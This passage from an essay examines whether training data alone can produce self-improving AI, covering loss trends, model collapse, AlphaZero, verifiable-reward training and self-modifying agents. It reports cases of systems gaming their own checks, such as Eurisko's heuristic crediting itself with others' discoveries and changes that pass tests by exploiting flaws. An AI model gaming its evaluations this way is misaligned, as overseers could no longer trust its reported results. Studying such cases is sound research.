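Pretraining loss can't reflect this improvement, because it measures how well the base model predicts each token of an existing text. Pachocki accepts this point. Mint's *Explained* quotes an acknowledgment in the OpenAI post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are therefore equally compatible with Pachocki's view that later training brings out abilities the base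 model already has and with the possibility that reinforcement learning creates new ones. Applying the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses would help decide between these explanations.

In either case, the gain didn't come from more pretraining text. Reinforcement learning changed the training task from predicting text to getting answers right, and the benchmarks in a capability index mostly measure whether answers are right. The improvement is consistent with step 2 of the four-step argument.

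A larger model may have confounded the comparison between the three Claude Sonnet models. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Understanding AI, December 2024) relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house. Anthropic reportedly used Opus to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. If so, some of the improvement at equal loss may have come from Opus's pretraining, which Sonnet's own loss wouldn't measure.

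Trends in the ECI also suggest that reinforcement learning was important. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, though OpenAI didn't release the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, until that September. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled in late 2025.

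Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead come from the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Timing alone can't show which explanation is right, but nostalgebraist's has the advantage of covering both companies.

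### The faster fall in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for most of this period, then began to drop quickly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one.

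The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times. Thirteen models provide few data points for estimating two slopes and the date of a break. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

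GPT-4o used a different tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, from GPT-4. This may have distorted the early part of the curve, and it is unclear whether the figures were adjusted for it. Suppose the penalties on all the tokens in a passage add up to 90. If the passage is split into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.9. If it is split into 90 longer tokens, the loss is 1.0, even though the model has predicted the passage equally well. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That switch wouldn't explain a faster fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

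Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Microsoft avoided it by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset with OpenAI's tokeniser, and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For wider comparisons, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a tokeniser divides the text.

OpenAI's own code is also a narrow sample of human writing. If later models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor measure of the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. But the series is more relevant to self-programming because it uses OpenAI's code. The models were getting better at predicting the code of a company that builds AI systems, which is the example that makes step 3 doubtful for language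 models. Predicting such code well is still different from working out what to change in it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy.

Nobody knows the loss floor for this dataset either. If it is 0.6, going from 0.904 to 0.76 removes 47 percent of the loss above the floor. If it is 0.3, the same change removes only 24 percent. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. That may be right, but it makes the view harder to test, because ability could then rise rapidly whether loss falls quickly or slowly.

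Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different datasets, so their curves can't show which has the better base model.

OpenAI's ability scores began rising faster in 2024, when its loss was nearly flat. When the loss started to fall quickly in 2026, neither the capability index nor METR's own index accelerated. If loss drove the capability index directly, that index should have accelerated then.

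In a note that Techkoll describes, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose as an explanation that ability depends both on how well a model predicts each token and on how effectively it uses many tokens to work through a problem. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens during 2024 and 2025, and more in prediction during 2026, while the index grew steadily. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR's notes receive less review than its full reports.

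The scales may also explain part of the discrepancy. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the assumptions of the scoring method determine the size of each step. Ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points lower down, and equal reductions in loss may not be equally important. Whether progress "accelerated" can therefore depend on the choice of scale. This objection applies less to Kaplan's main comparison because it relies on the ranking of the models. o3 scores higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, regardless of how the points are spaced.

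### What changed besides the data

None of these curves isolates the effect of data, because companies changed their computing budgets, network sizes and training methods as well as their datasets between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026. Unlike the learning curves from the scaling experiments, these curves compare finished products that differ in all these ways.

OpenAI attributes its 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, although it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use, and the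 loss would fall quickly for a while as the company caught up.

Understanding AI cites reports from late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by recent large training runs. OpenAI's run produced Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, which reportedly improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. gw doesn't claim that the explanation is certainly true, only that others should rule it out first. If it is true, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone, whereas continued automation of research could sustain the fall.

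Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Training figures for Claude models support this. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, many of them far fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below that level and, according to Anthropic, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison 2025). Large gains in ability were therefore possible without training runs above 10²⁶ operations, though computation may still have varied between the models, because 10²⁶ is only an upper limit.

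*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, reaching a given level of ability takes a sixth as much computation after one year and a thirty-sixth as much after two. Such estimates need careful reading because better training data can also reduce the computation required. A company that replaces poor web pages in its training data with well-chosen ones may appear to have found a more efficient algorithm.

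*My picture of the present in AI* counts data separately and guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computation and more spending on data. Kaplan also considers algorithms the largest cause. The record of frontier models therefore gives little support to the idea that data alone leads to general ability, but it doesn't refute the idea either, since no company has held everything else fixed and added only data.

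### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems, whose solutions can't be in the training data, are a good test of the strong reading of step 2, on which training can't produce skills unlike the training task. In November 2026, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. According to a headline on Techkoll, OpenAI also says that an AI model has disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional shape that can be continuously deformed into a sphere can also be smoothly deformed into one.

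Such results were no longer isolated by then. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved within six months in a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

djbinder finds no evidence that AI was mostly searching for counterexamples, which a computer can do by checking huge numbers of cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade.

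These results refute the common claim that a trained model can only reproduce what people have already written. How much they count against the strong reading depends, as with in-context learning, on whether the new skill counts as closely related to predicting text. If it does, the strong reading can still be true, but predicting text is then broad enough to include original research in mathematics. That makes it hard to argue in step 3 that research on AI systems is nothing like predicting text.

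A defender can reply that the relevant training was reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, so proving a famous conjecture is a much harder case of a task the models had practised. This is a reasonable defence of step 2, but the defender must then accept that practice on problems with known answers can lead to solutions that experts had failed to find for over a century. The defender also, much like Salvaggio, treats the checks rather than the training examples as the limit. A model could then surpass its training data wherever a reliable check exists, but might improve much less elsewhere.

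### Tasks that are hard to check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe such a limit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Proving a theorem is verifiable, while choosing a useful research question is open-ended because people may still disagree about the choice years later.

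Reinforcement learning with verifiers would tend to produce such a gap. A developer can let a model attempt a million programming exercises and score them automatically, but can't do the same with a million five-year research plans. Benchmarks and the indexes that combine them also favor tasks that are easy to score. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that the tasks are self-contained and easy to verify. In a real workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether someone did it well.

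METR acknowledges these limits. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes its researchers as writing that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Few of their tasks involve scarce resources or penalize mistakes, and none requires dealing with other autonomous agents. Witkin concludes that the chart gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, because a model that can reliably complete longer programming tasks is more useful to a programmer even if the rest of the job remains. But the chart does omit much of a general researcher's work.

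Naam makes a more direct comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal company data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that models complete in actual work. At an 80 percent success rate, the task length for OpenAI's models grew considerably from June to October, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam concludes that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks and so overstate what models can do in messier settings. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that recent gains in coding probably owe a lot to code interpreters, verification and the software around the model, rather than to larger models alone. The narrow reading of "more data by itself" excludes these additions.

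Improving an AI system involves both kinds of task. Reducing pretraining loss is among the easiest to score, since a program can compute the loss on held-out data without human judgement. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and the resulting models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Pachocki likewise thinks deep learning research could have a sudden run of discoveries like the one in mathematics. But unlike a proof, a new training method can need a full-scale run to test it, and gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months.

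## Experiments that train models on their own output

Language models write far faster than people, so developers who run short of human text could train a model on its own output. Zenil and colleagues calculate that a model cannot improve by only imitating its own output, and in experiments such models usually get worse. Models can improve when a verifier checks their output, and researchers now mostly disagree about how far that improvement can go.

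### How rare things disappear

Suppose that one word in 10,000 in a body of text is "heron". A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 10,000 words of its own. The chance that none of them is "heron" is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a successor trained only on the new text never sees the word and will never write it. If "heron" appears three times instead, the successor will learn a frequency three times the original. The frequency keeps drifting from one generation to the next, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

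Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. They show that even if every model perfectly copies the frequencies in its training sample, only one item eventually remains. The chance that a given item is the one that remains equals its original share, so "heron" disappears in 99.99 percent of cases. Models lose rare cases in early collapse and most of their variety in late collapse.

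Real networks add two more kinds of error. A network may be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks and puts much of its probability in the gap between them. Training may also end at a poor fit. The next model learns these errors from the output it is trained on and adds its own.

Sampling error alone reduces a model's diversity slowly when the samples are large. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random draws from a model differ. If each generation trains on N draws from the one before, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round. With ten draws per round, diversity halves in about seven rounds, but with a million draws it takes about 693,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) adds that the time a simple model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word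 occurred in the original text.

Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens. They had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block and used its output to train the next model. Over several generations, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 5 to 3.6 percent. The later models still did much better than OPT-125m had before it was trained on the articles, when its perplexity was 115.

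The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help, because the models then produced less suitable words and perplexity doubled. Keeping a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round left only minor damage.

The way the models generated text probably sped up the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to omit rare ones, even when the model has learned them.

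### Keeping the original data

In most early experiments, each model's output replaced the previous training data, whereas new text on the web is mostly added to what is already there. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements by training small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

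The first model, which had 9 million weights, reached a loss of 1.82 on held-out original stories. When new text replaced old, the loss was 2.39 for the fourth model and 2.91 for the tenth. When text accumulated, the fourth model's loss was 1.74. A fourth model trained on an equally large amount of purely synthetic text had a loss of 2.18, so the larger dataset alone doesn't explain the difference. Under replacement, a text-generation setting that strongly favours probable words raised the tenth model's loss to 9.85.

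The fall from 1.82 to 1.74 is not good evidence that the models learned anything new about stories from their own output. Each model went through its dataset once, so a bigger dataset also meant more training steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the "original" stories, so text written by a model isn't necessarily bad training data.

For a simple kind of model, linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulation limits the damage. If E₁ is the first model's expected error, the error after n rounds is

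$$E_n = E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

which never exceeds 1.65 times E₁. The batch that arrives in round i makes up only 1/i of the data. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁, along with the results for two kinds of replacement.

| Model | Replace | Replace with ever larger datasets | Accumulate |
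|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This appears to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who find that error doesn't grow without limit over many rounds. The two results can both be true, because *Strong Model Collapse* instead compares a mixture with the same total amount of purely real data and finds the mixture worse.

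Accumulation is only a partial remedy. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and glasses largely vanished from the generated faces. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works for sufficiently well-behaved models, but constructs others that collapse severely despite it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reviews this work and also credits accumulation with preventing complete collapse, but notes that feedback loops affect minority groups in the data most.

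The danger to developers is therefore smaller than the early results suggested, provided they keep their human text. But in the regression result, even the best case leaves later models slightly worse than the first. Preventing collapse doesn't make models improve, and more model-generated text won't replace the human text that developers lack. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that developers may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by training instead on data that systems generate as they interact with simulations and the real world.

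### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero is the clearest example of a system that improved on data it made itself. It began as a network with random weights that knew nothing about good play. For any position, the network gave a probability for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its training repeated a cycle:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explored many possible continuations, guided by the network's probabilities and estimates. Moves that led to good positions got more of the search.
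2. **Play.** The program chose its move according to how much search each option had received, and continued against itself until the game ended.
3. **Retrain.** For every position in the game, the network learned to predict the search's preferences and the actual result.

Apart from a term that discourages large weights, the loss for one position was

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

Here z is the actual result, p_a is the network's probability for move a, and π_a is the share of the search that went to that move. Suppose the network gave a sacrifice a probability of 5 percent, but the search found that the sacrifice forced checkmate, and 60 percent of the search went to it. Training then moved the network's probability for the sacrifice from 5 percent towards 60 percent. The next search started from better guesses and so used the same computing time better.

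The network would not have improved if it had trained only to copy its own move probabilities. The search gave it better ones to copy, and the rules provided a check on the search by determining which moves were legal and who had won. Applying the rules takes very little computation, never gives a wrong answer, and works for positions no human has seen. Nothing the network learned could change the rules. They could therefore provide correct feedback for as many games as the computers could play, against an opponent that improved at the same rate as the network.

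### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

AlphaZero's method doesn't transfer directly to language models. A Go player has at most a few hundred possible moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^4,600 possible answers that are 1,000 tokens long. A network with random weights would practically never produce a correct solution, so it would have no successes to learn from.

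Developers therefore start with a pretrained model, which already produces mostly sensible text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that pretraining makes some correct answers likely enough to find, but also keeps the model's attempts close to patterns it has already learned.

Developers then apply reinforcement learning with a verifier, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a known one. A common version of the method scores several solutions to the same problem and measures how far each score is above or below the group's average:

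$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, none is better or worse than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This seems to imply that RLVR can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes.

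### One attempt or many

To test this, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem it solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 99.4 percent. After training, it solves the first problem in 60 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen to 30 percent, while its pass@256 has fallen to 50 percent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

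Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after 450 steps of RLVR on competition mathematics.

| Problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
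| Held out | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts at 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a similar trained model solved 19, and the base model solved the same 19 plus four more. Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for most of those problems. The results were the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

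They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable without giving it new ways to reason. By contrast, a model trained on synthetic solutions from a stronger model did better than its own base model at every number of attempts.

If this conclusion held generally, it would strongly support step 2 of the four-step argument, because even a perfect verifier would only bring out skills that pretraining had supplied. But the measure is less decisive than it looks, because whether a model "can solve" a problem always depends on how many attempts it is allowed. With enough attempts, even random typing would solve every problem. Greater reliability at small steps can also bring harder problems within reach. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 20 percent of the time, it solves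 the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds 59 percent of the time. Whether this improvement counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

### Training that reaches new problems

ProRL, a 2025 training method, was the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. It trains for longer and on a wider variety of tasks, and periodically resets the reference model that the trained model is kept from drifting too far from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended the range of problems a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles about shapes made from letters.

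Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry, into a small programming language that no model had seen before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of these in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

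Ordinary RLVR had failed here, as the formula predicts, because no attempt succeeded. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Training on partial credit alone also stalled, with almost no complete solutions, but it brought the model close enough to succeed occasionally. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

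On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles could work instead, but only if those puzzles relied on a similar idea. Practice at matching patterns in a tape prepared the model for the target puzzles, but about equally difficult practice at treating a tape as a binary number did not.

In another experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. It then solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two familiar features, such as a moving box and gravity, up from almost none. It did much better on these than the letter-puzzle models of Zhao and colleagues did on unfamiliar combinations, perhaps because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without a new idea. It still scored near zero on motions that called for a different kind of solution. Reinforcement learning had extended the model's abilities,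 but mostly to problems similar to those it had practised, which fits the weak reading of step 2.

Other experiments found gains on problems that the base model hadn't solved. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images failed to solve any two-turn mazes in 512 attempts, but solved about 10 percent of them after training. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a weak test, though, because Yue and colleagues often found that the base model caught up with the trained one only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

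Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile the two sides in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. In their analysis, the size of an update depends on how often the model already chooses an option. Early training therefore strengthens good options that are already common and barely affects a better but rare one, which narrows the model's range. Once the common options approach their maximum probability, they gain little more. If the model then tries the rare option, training can make that option more likely, so the range may grow again.

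However, more steps don't reliably bring this second stage. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that between the 5th and 20th pass over the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Their explanation is that most of the training goes to the wrong problems. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on it can't raise pass@256 but can still reduce the variety of its solutions. During ordinary RLVR, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell and hid the gains.

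Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. They changed the scoring so that the model still learned to avoid its wrong answers. This raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. A refined version raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 points. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the seemingly new problems on rare occasions.

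By late 2026, the evidence suggested that both sides had described real effects. Ordinary RLVR on a narrow set of problems mainly improves reliability. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical training, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained version solved 19, so the team canceled a planned longer run. According to the guide, this result applies to its own method and doesn't show whether ProRL's would have done better. Training can do more than improve reliability when it uses partial credit, suitable practice problems or a focus on what the model can't yet do. People designed those aids in these experiments, none of which used a model close to the frontier.

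### Models that write their own problems

RLVR still needs problems, which usually come from people. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, removes this need in programming by having one pretrained model both propose problems and solve them. The model may give a short program and an input and ask for the output, give the program and an output and ask for an input that produces it, or give several input-output pairs and ask for the program. The system checks answers by running the code.

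The model gets the highest reward for proposing problems that it solves only occasionally. Problems that it always or never solves get no reward, so the difficulty rises as the model improves. On average across coding and mathematics tests, Absolute Zero did better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. As with AlphaZero, the model produced all the exercises, but the programming language determined which answers were right.

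R-Zero, also from 2025, trains a model without that outside check. One copy of the model writes mathematics problems in ordinary language, and another copy answers each several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half of the second copy's answers match the most common one. A model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks this way. But over three rounds, as the problems became harder, the share of most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent.

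A simple case shows why voting helps at first and then stops helping. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model answers it 11 times. If each attempt is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 75 percent of the time, and training on the majority answer corrects occasional mistakes. If each attempt is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 25 percent of the time. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, and the model's answers agree with each other more often. As in the closed loop that Zenil and colleagues tested, the model has no internal sign of the error.

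### Where checking is cheap

The training loops that improved all had a way to reject answers the model preferred. AlphaZero used the result of the game, the Manufactoria model used tests, and Absolute Zero ran code. Repeated imitation had no such check, and R-Zero's vote worked only while the model was usually right. Having a check mattered more than whether a person or a machine produced the training data. How far this approach can go therefore depends on how reliably answers can be checked and how much effort that takes, both of which vary greatly between fields.

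| Field | Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | the rules | covers only the game |
| Formal mathematics | a proof checker | someone must state the theorem correctly |
| Mathematics with known answers | comparison with the answer | accepts lucky guesses |
| Programming | tests and measured speed | tests miss some faults |
| Engineering | simulation or measurement | simulations can be inaccurate and measurements slow |
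| Experimental science | an experiment | often slow and expensive |
| Choosing research questions | expert judgement | slow, and experts disagree |

A check that is easy to run can still reward the wrong thing. If a test suite for a sorting program contains only three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass. In mathematics, Chen and colleagues found that base models scored better when the checker accepted a correct answer in any marked box. They think part of the early gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from learning to present answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning.

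Programming also has the advantage that a test suite can show when a program is partly right. Grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes much more work. Sun and colleagues expect that step-by-step proof checkers, simulations and detailed marking schemes could bring similar partial credit to mathematics and science. That would help most where people already know what a good result looks like. A researcher studying an unfamiliar process may first have to decide what to measure and which experiment would distinguish two explanations, and no existing test can score those choices in advance.

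## Experiments with AI systems that rewrite themselves or train other models

An AI system's scaffold is a program, and programs are easy to test. The system can write a change to its scaffold, run the changed version on practice problems and keep the change if the score goes up. Researchers have tried this with scaffolds, with training methods and, in November 2026, with a model's own weights. These experiments are relevant to step 3 of the four-step argument because they show how well models trained on human text and on practice with checkable tasks can already change themselves. They don't show what extra data would do by itself, because nobody gave the systems more text to learn from. People chose the goal and the final test in every case, so none of the results is general self-programming.

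### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Lenat's Eurisko wrote, changed and rated its own heuristics, and could apply the same process to itself. Its best-known results came in Traveller TCS, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The program designed fleets, simulated battles and adjusted its designs after losing. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the field, Eurisko won the national championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

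Eurisko also produced an early case of a system gaming its own test. One heuristic made no important discoveries but added its name as a discoverer whenever another heuristic made one, which raised its usefulness rating almost to the maximum. This was possible because the heuristics could write to the records behind the ratings, which had no outside check like the simulated battles used to test the fleets.

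Hall attributes Eurisko's stall to the limits of search, and thinks the same limits apply to genetic programming, which evolves programs by random variation and selection. Each discovery gives a program more material to combine, but makes the search larger. With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs to try, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Unless the program gets better at choosing what to try, its discoveries become rarer. In 1983, Lenat himself attributed the stall partly to how the programs stored ideas. In AM, Eurisko's predecessor, a mathematical concept was a short piece of code, and a small random change often produced another sensible concept. Heuristics needed longer code, which random changes usually ruined.

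Language models ease this problem because they are trained on a great deal of human code. They generate changes like those a programmer might make, so a much larger share of the changes at least run. This is one way training data has clearly contributed to self-programming.

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, avoids trial and error altogether. It is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. If U is the program's score on its goal, the proof must establish that

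$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep the current code}]$$

The proof relies on a formal description of the program, its computer, its surroundings and its goal. If the description is right, the expected score can only go up.

Such proofs are rarely practical. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a coding agent would solve more problems if instructed to run the tests before submitting. The answer depends on how a network with billions of weights responds to the added instruction, and nobody can derive that from axioms. But running the agent on a few hundred problems with and without the instruction gives a fairly good estimate. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes how later systems replaced the proof with this kind of test. They lost the guarantee that a proof provides, because a change can do well on a test by luck or by exploiting a flaw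 in it.

### Coding agents that edit their own scaffolds

*Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes the best-known of these systems. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each a scaffold around a language model whose weights stay fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent, which reads its own code and records of its failures, then writes a modified version of itself. The new version attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores below the current best, because later versions of a mediocre agent are sometimes excellent.

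The agents could change their own code, including their tools and instructions, but not the test problems or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese article on self-improvement experiments, reports that the agents' score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 percent. Their score on Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and better ways of handling long histories, and had started writing several solutions and comparing them.

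A further comparison tested whether the agents also became better at improving themselves. When the agent that wrote the modifications stayed the same throughout, the SWE-bench score reached only 39 percent, compared with 50 percent when that agent could improve too. On these figures, 11 of the 30 points gained depended on the agent getting better at writing modifications. This is some of the most direct evidence of a recursive gain, but it comes from one comparison on one benchmark.

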